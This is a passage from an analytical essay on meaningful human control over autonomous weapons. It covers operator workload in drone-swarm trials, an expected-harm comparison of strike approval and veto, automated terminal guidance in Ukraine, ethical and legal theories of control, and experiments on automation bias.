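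It's better to work backwards from the time a careful decision needs. At two minutes each, 1,000 decisions an hour would take 34 approvers working without a break, or 48 working 70 percent of the time. At ten minutes each, the numbers would be 167 and almost 240, respectively. These numbers cover only people on duty, so a force fighting around the clock in eight-hour shifts would need three times as many. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. At that pace, five approvers on duty would have had about seven minutes per target. The aim of 1,000 decisions an hour is far faster than the pace in any published strike count, although it includes decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to attack.

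Those dismissals make the average misleading. If five approvers dismiss 900 of the 1,000 possible targets at five seconds per target, they have 135 seconds for each of the remaining 100, rather than the average of 18. But this works only if the software or the analysts have correctly sorted the easy cases from the hard ones. An assessor should ask for the average and shortest times spent on approved strikes, separately from dismissals.

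The calculation is most useful for ruling systems out. If a person would have only four seconds for each attack, no amount of training will turn those approvals into considered judgements. The calculation can't show whether people use their time well, because someone with ten minutes may still accept whatever the machine recommends.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The best-documented trial of one person directing a large swarm was part of OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The programme was aimed at future small infantry units using swarms of 250 or more aircraft, according to The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on one team's part in the final exercise, held in November 2021 at a mock town in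 Fort Campbell.

The commander worked out of sight of the robots, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a three-dimensional model. Before a mission, the team prepared a plan that the commander could launch in stages. The commander could also order new tasks, such as surveying a particular building, and let the software choose drones or ground robots with suitable equipment. The robots found their own routes and returned when their batteries ran low.

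Adams and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title. They estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Of 12,181 usable estimates from 12 shifts, 377, or about 3 percent, reached the level they classed as overload. The longest continuous period of overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, during a shift in which the communications network kept failing.

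That average includes quiet periods. On the day important visitors came, the commander tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible for the first 35 minutes. About 16 percent of the estimates in that period were in overload. After the visitors left, the share fell below 5 percent.

The headline total of 103 robots includes every different vehicle, real or simulated, that the commander deployed during the two-hour shift on the visitors' day, so it isn't the number in action at one time. The team had 91 real vehicles ready that day, and the commander deployed 74 of them while the visitors watched. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles. On the last day the team lined up 140 real vehicles, but two commanders shared them, each taking half of the team's area.

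Each commander also had help running the swarm from other team members, who changed batteries, watched for danger on the ground, looked after the network and told the commander which orders to give. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project since 2017. The trial can't settle whether ordinary soldiers with a few weeks of training would do worse, or just as well once engineers had finished the software.

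The researchers also couldn't measure visual workload, because the headset had no eye tracker. Visual workload is probably a large part of the job when someone is watching a hundred moving objects. In its place, they used an average value from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft.

For lethal force, the most important limitation is that the targets were printed tags, similar to simple barcodes. Each tag stood for something such as a civilian, an enemy fighter or a bomb. When a robot read a tag, the software looked up its meaning and put the right icon on the commander's map, so the commander never had to decide whether a blurry figure was holding a rifle or a shovel. Robots "neutralised" an enemy by Bluetooth. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that more recognition errors might increase the workload. They had tried live video in earlier exercises, but found it of little use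 outdoors because the pictures were poor and the network was slow.

Both commanders said that choosing vehicles one by one added to their workload. In one shift the team mixed real and simulated drones in the launch area, and a commander had to launch only the simulated ones because launching a real one by mistake could have injured the safety crew. This commander described feeling "red lined" by such work, while the other didn't recall ever being so overloaded that performance suffered. One of the two said that without automatic allocation they were "stuck in the mud" and couldn't attend to higher-level tasks.

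The exercise came closest to strike approval when the commanders had to sort through similar-looking objects and a mistake could hurt someone. Both found this stressful. One also described sending orders when the positions on the map were at least half a minute out of date: "We were flying blind." A robot driving to a building can usually correct for an old position, but a strike approved using an old position could kill someone who has since moved there.

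Long shifts add to the strain. OFFSET shifts lasted up to three and a half hours, and the commanders' reported fatigue rose during the longer ones. *From One to Many* (2024), a study of people working with robot swarms, found that people perceived the task as harder as the number of active robots rose, particularly in longer sessions. In a statement about delivery drones, quoted by The Engineer, Adams said she wasn't presenting the team's work as "a final solution that shows everything is OK".

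### Swarms on order

Militaries now want to make this kind of control ordinary equipment. In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge, which offers up to $100 million in prizes for software that lets one person direct a mixed fleet in the air, on land and at sea. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who leads the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, said people should command in plain language, "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors" (Defense One, 2026).

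Breaking Defense notes that soldiers under fire would rather speak than type, but voice software has lagged behind text software and would have to work despite the noise of battle. The software must also turn a loosely worded order into exact instructions for many different machines.

Even if it succeeds, it will reduce only part of what Olsen and Goodrich called interaction effort. Plain language makes an order easier to express, and good software can help to plan it. But the operator still has to understand what is happening around each group of drones, and they thought this was the likelier limit. The operator may need to look for three minutes before giving an order that takes three seconds to say.

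On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that the programme had "advanced". The announcement, carried in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), quotes a programme official as saying that the software will cut operators' workload, but it gives no workload measurement to support this. It also gives no fleet size or error rate, and states that the results will be public when the challenge is complete. It describes how operators will "task, manage and understand" the vehicles, but doesn't mention who would authorise them to fire.

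Drone wingmen pose a slightly different problem, because the person in charge may also be flying a fighter. *USAFE boss shares 'vignettes' for CCA drone employment in Europe* (Harper, 2026) reports that the US Air Force wants 500 of these drones, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, by 2032. Lieutenant General Jason Hinds, who commands US air forces in Europe, told reporters that possible uses include shooting down attack drones and cruise missiles, destroying air defences and possibly attacking ground forces. Harper doesn't say how many drones each pilot would control.

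The fan-out formula suggests why that number may be small. Suppose a pilot spends 60 percent of the time flying, navigating and staying alive. If each wingman needs as much attention as the drone in the first example, the remaining 40 percent is enough for two. A controller on the ground, or a pilot whose wingmen need less help, could manage more. The missions also differ in how much judgement they need. A cruise missile over the sea is rarely mistaken for anything civilian, but a vehicle on a road often could be.

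Chinese demonstrations of one soldier with a large swarm call for the same caution. Footage of many drones flying in formation can show that they launch, keep their distance and respond to a group order. That is a real achievement, and it could let a very small unit attack with great force. But the footage can't show whether the soldier chose the targets, whether the drones would hold fire if the soldier didn't respond, or whether the flight was scripted. A trial of how many attacks one person can properly authorise would need realistic targets with civilians among them, operators who hadn't built the system, and a published count of wrong approvals and missed vetoes.

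### Commanding instead of controlling

It may be a mistake to expect one person to judge every target. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that as robots become more autonomous and increasingly outnumber people, the human role moves from control to command. They think "meaningful human control" assumes fairly simple machines and a human who micromanages them. Their alternative builds on mission command, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve, within what limits and at what risk, and trusting them to work out how.

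This is a serious argument, because commanders have never approved every shot. An officer with a hundred soldiers can't watch every rifle, yet nobody concludes that the officer has lost control of the soldiers. If fan-out limited armies in this way, they could never have grown beyond a few people.

An officer can command a hundred soldiers because each of them also makes judgements. A soldier who sees that the figure in a doorway is a child can hold fire, and can be held responsible if he doesn't. Hepworth and colleagues rate machines as only partly able to meet several principles of mission command. When drones replace the soldiers, either someone still has to look at and approve each target, which brings back the workload, or software makes the judgement within limits the commander set beforehand. Leaving the judgement to software may be acceptable for missiles over open water, but on a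 busy street the commander would be relying on it to recognise the child.

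## Choosing between approval, veto and limits set in advance

The choice between approval and veto matters most when targets arrive faster than the operator can check them. To choose, a force has to estimate how many of the unchecked targets would be wrong and how bad each kind of mistake would be. The force can also limit in advance where, when and what the system may attack, which changes both estimates.

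### Twelve targets in a minute

Suppose a system detects twelve targets at once and gives the operator 60 seconds to respond. The operator needs 15 seconds to check each target, so they can check only four. If the system needs approval to fire, it holds fire on the other eight, but if the operator has only a veto, it attacks them.

Let p be the chance that an unchecked target is wrong, M the harm done by a missed threat, and H the harm done by a wrongful attack. Requiring approval does harm when the unchecked target was a real threat, so it costs (1 − p) × M per unchecked target on average. Relying on a veto does harm when the target was wrong, so it costs p × H. The veto therefore does less harm when

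p × H < (1 − p) × M

which is the same as

p < M ÷ (M + H)

If a missed threat counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrongful attack as 4, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20 percent. The table applies these values to the eight unchecked targets.

| Chance that a target is wrong | Harm under approval | Harm under veto |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| 10 percent | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| 20 percent | 6.4 | 6.4 |
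| 30 percent | 5.6 | 9.6 |
| 50 percent | 4.0 | 16.0 |

The threshold is 50 percent if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 1 percent if a wrongful attack is 99 times worse. Nobody can measure M and H exactly, and a commander under fire will probably put M higher than a villager near the target would. Still, the formula implies that anyone who defends a veto when one target in ten is wrong must think a wrongful attack is less than nine times as bad as a missed threat.

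The formula assumes that the operator checks the four targets equally well under both arrangements. It also treats eight mistakes as eight times as bad as one. If the software mistakes one model of bus for a rocket launcher, it could get all eight wrong together. A force that especially fears such a disaster should use a lower threshold.

More operators can make the choice unnecessary. Three operators could check all twelve targets within the 60 seconds, so an assessor should ask why the force can't provide three before accepting a veto.

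### Missiles heading for a ship

Now suppose the twelve targets are missiles approaching a warship. If one operator has to check and approve each target before the guns fire, eight missiles get through, and one may be enough to sink the ship. If the wrong targets are only debris or decoys, shooting at them wastes little more than ammunition. Even if H were a tenth of M, the threshold would be 91 percent, so the crew should let the guns fire at almost anything that looks like a missile.

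This is the strongest case for a veto, and even supporters of strict human control accept it. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) would allow control by veto only for weapons that defend against objects, not people. Its examples are the Phalanx, Iron Dome and MANTIS, a German system that protects against incoming shells and missiles. It also calls for surroundings predictable enough for such a weapon.

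Approval can also work if the question is simple enough, as it is for Iron Dome's operators, who decide almost instantly whether to launch. Someone who needs only five seconds per target can approve all twelve in a minute, but five seconds is only long enough to judge something like whether the object is a rocket.

H is much larger if the wrong target might be an aircraft with people on board. US Patriot batteries shot down friendly jets in 2003. If each of the eight unchecked objects has a 1 percent chance of being a friendly aircraft, there is about an 8 percent chance that at least one is. Keeping friendly aircraft away from the ship reduces that risk without slowing the guns. Requiring human approval doesn't guarantee safety, since the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* chose to fire on an Iranian airliner in 1988.

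### Jamming and the last seconds in Ukraine

Drones account for 95 percent of battlefield strikes in the war in Ukraine, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister quoted in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026). Many of these drones lose contact with their pilots just before they hit. Russian jamming or a steep dive can cut the link.

Ukrainian engineers have responded by automating the final approach. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment and a former drone operator, says that a large share of modern Ukrainian drones can lock on to a target (24 Канал, *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, 2026, relaying a Business Insider report). The operator finds and marks an object, and onboard software tracks it and corrects the drone's course until impact, even if the link fails. Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*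 (June 2026) likewise reported that pilots still flew the drones by hand, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last stretch.

| System | Who picks the target | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Hornet and LITAVR drones, and the TFL-1 add-on module (Ukraine) | The operator | Tracks the marked target and steers to impact without a link |
| Bumblebee drone (Ukraine) | Unclear when it flies without a pilot | Recognises a target from a stored set, locks on and steers to impact |
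| Most automated interceptors of enemy drones (Ukraine) | The operator | Does everything after that, or up to 95 percent of the process |
| Molniya drone with AI (Russia) | The software, according to an analysis of wreckage | Finds, selects and attacks |

Among the Ukrainian cases, it is unclear whether the Bumblebee chooses its own targets. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that it can work with or without a pilot, including under jamming. That might mean it can find and attack targets on its own, or only that it can finish an attack a person started. Zhluktenko says Ukrainian drones are not yet fully autonomous and that operators still make the final choice of target. The defence ministry's 95 percent figure is compatible with this, because the remaining 5 percent includes the choice of target.

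A drone that locks on to a target an operator has marked is different from one that fires because nobody vetoed it. Suppose twelve operators each mark a target and jamming then cuts the link to eight of the drones. If they needed a live link until impact, those eight attacks would fail. With automated guidance, the eight drones continue towards targets that a person has looked at. A target can still be wrong if the operator misjudged it, the software's lock jumped to another object, or something changed on the ground, but the risk should be lower than for targets nobody has checked.

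The operator loses the power to call off the attack. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds. Someone walking out of a nearby house can cover about 25 metres in that time. The risk may be acceptable in a trench line that civilians left long ago, but it's much greater on an inhabited street.

Fibre-optic drones also counter jamming, and they keep the operator in charge until impact. They trail a thin cable that carries the video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that they now make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Within the cable's reach, therefore, jamming alone doesn't force an army to automate the final approach. But armies have a second reason to automate, which a cable doesn't address. Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics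 told Business Insider that automation lets one operator control more drones, which matters to an army with fewer soldiers than its enemy.

### Attacks among civilians

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. According to LB.ua, an analysis of the wreckage showed that the drone had chosen the target itself. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computer module on board, with readable object-recognition software.

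Those parts alone wouldn't prove much, because a drone that only locks on to a target its pilot has marked may carry similar ones. The finding depends on what the drone was programmed to do, and it comes from one side in the war. It is plausible, though. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. She also reports that Russia attacked Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance, which may mean only that they navigate by themselves.

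The approval formula gives a very different answer in a city because both H and p are larger there. Suppose that software recognises 95 percent of rocket launchers and mistakes 2 percent of other vehicles for launchers. On a desert track where 900 of every 1,000 vehicles are launchers, it flags 855 launchers and 2 other vehicles, so well under 1 percent of its targets are wrong. In a city where 20 of every 1,000 vehicles are launchers, the same software flags 19 launchers and about 20 other vehicles, so just over half of its targets are wrong.

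If the twelve targets came from that city, about four of the eight unchecked ones would be wrong. With H at four times M, a veto would do about four times as much harm as approval. The assessor therefore can't choose between them using a manufacturer's test score, and needs the share of wrong targets in the place where the force will use the weapon.

An attack that passes the threshold can still be unlawful. At an 18 percent chance of error the formula favours a veto, but the duty to verify targets still applies, and a commander can't knowingly attack civilians just because the average result is better. The formula is therefore more useful for ruling out a veto than for justifying one.

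### What human control is for

Catching mistakes is the only reason considered so far for having an operator, and it would not justify keeping one if the machine were accurate enough. Theories of meaningful human control offer other reasons, but they differ on whether the operator has to be watching at the moment of attack.

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the term in 2013. Lena Trabucco, a lawyer writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, lists the group's three elements. The people responsible need adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the weapon's effects. An operator must start the attack by a positive action. And those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. If each of the twelve strikes is a separate attack, a veto fails this standard for the eight that nobody checked.

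Trabucco objects that the law already requires attackers to gather such information, that requiring a positive action loses the speed of autonomy, and that accountability after an attack doesn't change how the weapon behaves. Her point about speed is convincing for missile defence but much weaker for a parked truck that will still be there in ten minutes. Accountability can also affect behaviour before a strike, because people who expect to answer for it have a reason to take more care.

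*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), by the political scientist Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36, argues that someone who presses "fire" because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control. In their view, control also requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information, the chance to act in time, and accountability. An operator who approved all twelve targets at five seconds each would satisfy the demand for positive action but might well fail this test.

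Roff later complained that people had misread meaningful human control as requiring a person to pull the trigger for every shot. In *Magnifying human confusion* (2024), published by CERL, a University of Pennsylvania ethics centre, she writes that the term meant the processes and rules by which people govern force, since nobody physically controls an arrow or a missile after releasing it. This seems hard to reconcile with Article 36's demand for control over "individual attacks", but in law an attack can be larger than a single shot. If the twelve strikes count as one attack, one approval might cover them all. Much of the disagreement is about how large an attack one decision can cover.

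Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre (2015) also started from ordinary military practice. They asked that operators make informed, conscious decisions, that they have enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and that weapons be well tested and used by trained people. A homing missile that nobody can recall meets their standard if the person who launched it knew enough about the target.

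The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for meaningful human control. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation. Under "tracing", at least one person must have a proper moral understanding of what the system does. If a child runs up to the target after a drone has locked on, the attack can still satisfy tracing, because the operator who chose the target may fully understand the weapon. But if the drone flies on, it fails tracking, because it hasn't responded to an obvious reason to stop. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition.

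Amoroso and Tamburrini think human control should catch failures that engineers didn't foresee, give courts someone to hold responsible, and ensure that a moral agent decides about life and death. They reject a single level of control for all weapons because the right level depends on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. By default, they would require a person to pick the target, either alone or from the software's suggestions. States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses. In some, a person would only have to approve a target that the software has picked, and in others a person would only have a veto.

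Varying the level of control can reduce harm in the twelve-target example. Suppose that five of the eight unchecked targets are in open desert, where 2 percent are wrong, and three are in a village, where half are wrong. If H is four times M, requiring approval for all eight results in 6.4 units of harm, and so does relying on a veto for all eight. Using a veto in the desert and approval in the village reduces the harm to 1.9 units. The operator could reduce it further by checking the village targets first.

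In *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (Just Security), Trabucco divides control among three groups over the whole life of a weapon. Developers choose the training data and design the screen, commanders decide where and when to use the weapon, and operators guide, watch and stop it. She thinks operators may have the least control, because they get tired, trust machines too much and can't keep up.

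Trabucco's article for the Modern War Institute gives an example. A drone finds enemy forces in a vehicle that will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds, and asks for permission to strike. The operator is still thinking when the drone fires with one second left, killing six civilians. Trabucco wants investigators to look beyond the operator, and they should, because somebody designed the request to treat no reply as approval, and a planner sent the drone there. But describing control as spread across many people can also hide a lack of it. If none of them could have stopped this strike once the vehicle neared the houses, their earlier decisions together didn't give them that power.

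Other critics think the idea is too vague to regulate weapons. In *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Masoud Zamani points out that the phrase isn't a recognised military term and that proposals mix legal duties with technical features. He thinks the idea works better as a guide for designing and reviewing weapons than as a test in battle. The United States argues that no fixed level of human judgement suits every situation. That is true, but Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal already allows for it.

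### Can a weapon be under control when nobody is watching?

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. He argues that meaningful control requires people only in the policy loop.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or send it over farmland at night, when enemy tanks may be there but farmers are unlikely to be using their machines. Wood says the commander is still in control even if the weapon hits a bulldozer, because a person can control a weapon without controlling everything it does. He compares the commander to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies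 are firing, knowing that civilians might be inside.

Wood also says that demanding live control over every attack would rule out missile defences that almost nobody objects to. He doubts that a person at a screen always adds control, because people who simply defer to software have handed their will over to it, even if they press the button. An operator who trusts the software and approves all twelve targets may well have less influence over the result than a commander who spent a day deciding where and when to send the weapon.

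This is a good reason not to treat a live operator as proof of control. But Wood's standard for control is low. He says that someone who fires blindly into the air still controls the gun and is using it criminally. If so, showing that a commander controls a weapon doesn't show that using it is permissible. Wood accepts this, and says that some autonomous weapons should never be used, including ones that keep learning in the field. He also assumes that the people using these weapons are competent and acting in good faith.

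The grenade comparison weakens as the time between launch and strike grows. A grenade explodes within seconds, but Amoroso and Tamburrini note that Israel's Harpy NG drone can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours. In that time an enemy could move a radar next to a school, so even a commander's careful decision may no longer fit the situation. Amoroso and Tamburrini object similarly to the Dutch government's view that control at the planning stage is enough. Such control may work for fixed targets that planners know in advance, but not for targets that appear during the mission.

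### The freedom not to fire

A different argument for human control applies even if machines make fewer mistakes than people. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) assume that autonomous weapons follow the law of war at least as well as soldiers do. They point out that this law permits attacks on enemy soldiers but never requires them, so a soldier can always decide not to shoot.

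Shany and Shereshevsky use a story from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers. He could lawfully have shot at the man but didn't feel like it. An autonomous weapon that attacks every lawful target would have fired. They value the choice itself, whether it comes from pity, principle or a whim, because it means that nobody's death is settled in advance. They also worry that such weapons would always use all the force the law allows.

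One objection is that people can also choose cruelty. Angry or frightened soldiers kill civilians, and a machine that never does so might save more lives than occasional human mercy. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh their argument. They also accept that the argument would be weaker if engineers built machines that sometimes held back as people do, though they see few signs that states plan to build such machines.

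Their argument supports some forms of human control much better than others. It hardly applies to missile defence, because a missile can't be shown mercy. It's strongest when the operator can see a human target clearly enough to notice the trousers. A blurry shape in a yellow box gives the operator little reason to hold back. They count a person on the loop as meaningful control, but under a veto in the twelve-target example, nobody looks at eight of the people, so those eight have no chance of mercy. Their reasoning therefore favours approval over a rushed veto when the targets are people.

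It also describes a case that Wood's commander couldn't have planned for. A commander can order a weapon to attack only tanks, or to ignore anyone with raised hands if the software can recognise them, but nobody writing such rules in advance would have thought of a man holding up his trousers. Whether losing the chance to spare him matters more than the mistakes a machine might avoid is a moral judgement that measuring accuracy can't settle.

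### Limits on area, duration and target type

Limits set in advance matter most when nobody can approve or veto an attack, but they also reduce the number of hard decisions that reach an operator. Zamani notes that states want people to be able to limit a weapon's targets, area, mission duration and scale of use.

Area and duration work together. The expected number of wrongful attacks is roughly

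area × duration × how often lookalikes appear × chance of mistaking one

Suppose that one bulldozer enters each square kilometre every 50 hours, and Wood's anti-tank weapon misidentifies one in five as a tank. If the weapon searches one square kilometre for one hour, the expected number of wrongful attacks is 0.004, or one in 250 missions. If it searches 25 square kilometres for nine hours, the expected number is 0.9, or almost one per mission, provided it has enough ammunition. Using the weapon only at night, when there might be a tenth as many bulldozers, would reduce that to 0.09. Limiting the number of attacks also helps, because a drone with one warhead can make at most one wrongful attack.

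Limits on target type affect both how often mistakes happen and how bad they are. A radar gives off a signal that few civilian objects share, while a pickup truck used by fighters looks much like one used by civilians. People are the hardest targets to define in advance, because a soldier who is wounded or surrendering may no longer be a lawful target. Amoroso and Tamburrini would therefore require at least approval for attacks on people, even where no civilians are present, such as in a desert or on the high seas.

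Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that drawing a box on a map usually gives the operator enough control. Their example is Brimstone, a British missile that can search for targets inside an area marked by its operator. The missile can't circle and wait, so the operator must already believe there are targets in the box, but the missile still chooses which ones to hit. An earlier version that worked only in this way didn't meet the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and the Royal Air Force had it modified so that a person could pick the target with a laser. They accept limits in place of a live decision only if the area and time are so small that the choice of target is really the operator's. A salvo against one particular line of tanks could meet that test.

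An assessor should also ask what enforces each limit. Wood points out that some limits are physical. A drone with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away, and one with a single grenade can't bring down a large building. A software boundary is less dependable because it relies on the drone's estimate of its own position, which jamming of satellite navigation could make unreliable. Some Ukrainian drones compare camera images with satellite maps instead, but that may fail in fog or over featureless ground. A timer that shuts the weapon down after an hour works without a radio link or position data.

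Finally, a limit's value depends on the information used to set it. Roff and Moyes say that a person should start a weapon while that information is still relevant. The weapon should also stop running before the information goes out of date. If scouts saw an empty road at noon, their report doesn't justify letting a drone hunt there at six, when people are driving home from work.

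## Testing whether the operator can and does refuse

An operator with a working veto button, a clear picture and two minutes to decide may still let nearly every attack go ahead. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told a US congressional hearing in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An assessor therefore has to see what operators do when the machine is wrong.

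### How people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on software auditing that also reviews research on people, distinguishes two kinds of error that it causes. An operator who approves a strike on a bus because the software labelled it a launcher makes an error of commission. An operator who misses a problem because the software didn't flag it makes an error of omission. Omission is especially dangerous when the operator has only a veto, because the attack goes ahead unless the operator objects.

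Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. People lose it when software takes over the steps that built it. For example, a naval controller who compares missiles by hand to pick one for a new target learns which ones other targets will soon need. If a computer picks the missile, the controller can still refuse the choice but may no longer know of a reason to, such as another target's need for that missile.

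Skill fades more slowly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study of doctors looking for precancerous growths in the bowel. After their clinics introduced AI, the share of examinations without AI in which they found at least one growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Other changes at the clinics might explain part of that drop, and *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that evidence on such effects is still scarce. People may also pick up a machine's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, volunteers who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. An analyst who has spent a year confirming launchers flagged by software could likewise start to repeat its false identifications.

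### Missiles, aircraft and a robot

Cummings, who later ran the four-drone simulation with Mitchell, studied this problem in the early 2000s, when the US Navy was designing a Tomahawk cruise missile that a controller could redirect in flight. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether the screen should rank the missiles available for a new target. Sixty-four students trained for about an hour and a half, then chose a missile from a printed table twice, once with the computer's ranking and once without. For half of them, the computer's recommendation was wrong because of intelligence it couldn't take into account.

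The ranking made students faster but not significantly more accurate. They made more mistakes when it was wrong than when it was right. Cummings and Guerlain therefore left the ranking out of the next prototype, which listed every missile that could reach the target and let the controller compare them.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Each person did ten rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could switch answers. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

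People switched in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Since random advice would agree with a person's first answer about half the time, they probably switched in close to half of the disagreements. With an AI adviser, the estimated switching rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI. It peaked at 25 percent for those with a little more and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that more knowledge corrects this.

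However, the curve includes every change of mind, even from a wrong answer to a right one. The volunteers also did barely better than guessing during practice, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of 5 with no time limit. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser, so much of this switching may have been sensible.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues gave volunteers a task they could do better than chance. Volunteers saw eight images marked as containing enemies or civilians, each for 650 milliseconds. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the volunteer had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. The volunteer then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

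| | First study, 135 people | Second study, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to kill or spare reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Accuracy fell because the volunteers were usually right at first, so a robot that contradicted them at random was usually wrong. They gave way even though the robot's introduction included a warning that it could make mistakes. But they got no feedback, so they couldn't discover its advice was worthless. They resisted more when they had first seen civilians than when they had first seen enemies, which suggests they took the killing seriously.

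### Cadets and doctors

The closest evidence on soldiers comes from military academies. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also young and university-educated. They estimate that when an AI gave wrong advice on easy rounds, cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent.

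Military education may explain the gap, but the cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77 percent correct in practice against the other group's 52 percent. The statistical model adjusts for this, though it can't remove every difference between two groups surveyed three years apart.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would mean that people distrust good advice far more often than they trust bad advice. That figure is doubtful because it is supposed to cover only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person, and the cadets' count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed and the cadet had nothing to reject. The paper counts 516 rounds of contradiction for the cadets, but 236 cadets doing five easy rounds each, with an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions, would have had only about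 524 rounds of AI advice in total.

Advice can also change how people weigh lives. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, at the expense of civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answer, in almost equal proportions whether the adviser was a robot or a human. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed again. The dilemma has no correct answer to score the cadets against, and the study had no comparison group that reconsidered without advice. Still, an officer judging proportionality makes this kind of trade, and the results suggest that a confident recommendation could sway that judgment.

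Experts also defer to incorrect AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 percent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced.

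Language models add another difficulty, because they can attach sources to a wrong answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors answer questions about skin disease, see a language model's answer with its citations, and then answer again. Seeing the model's answer raised their overall accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

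In 48 cases a doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a citation did. The numbers are small, and the questions with convincing citations may have been harder. But the same thing could happen when software attaches an intelligence report to a target. The officer might see that a report exists without checking that it describes the building being targeted.

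### What volunteers can't show

Participants in these experiments couldn't kill anyone and didn't risk a promotion by delaying a strike. The prospect of real deaths might make an operator more careful than a student with a simulated missile, but pressure from an impatient commander might make the operator less careful. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

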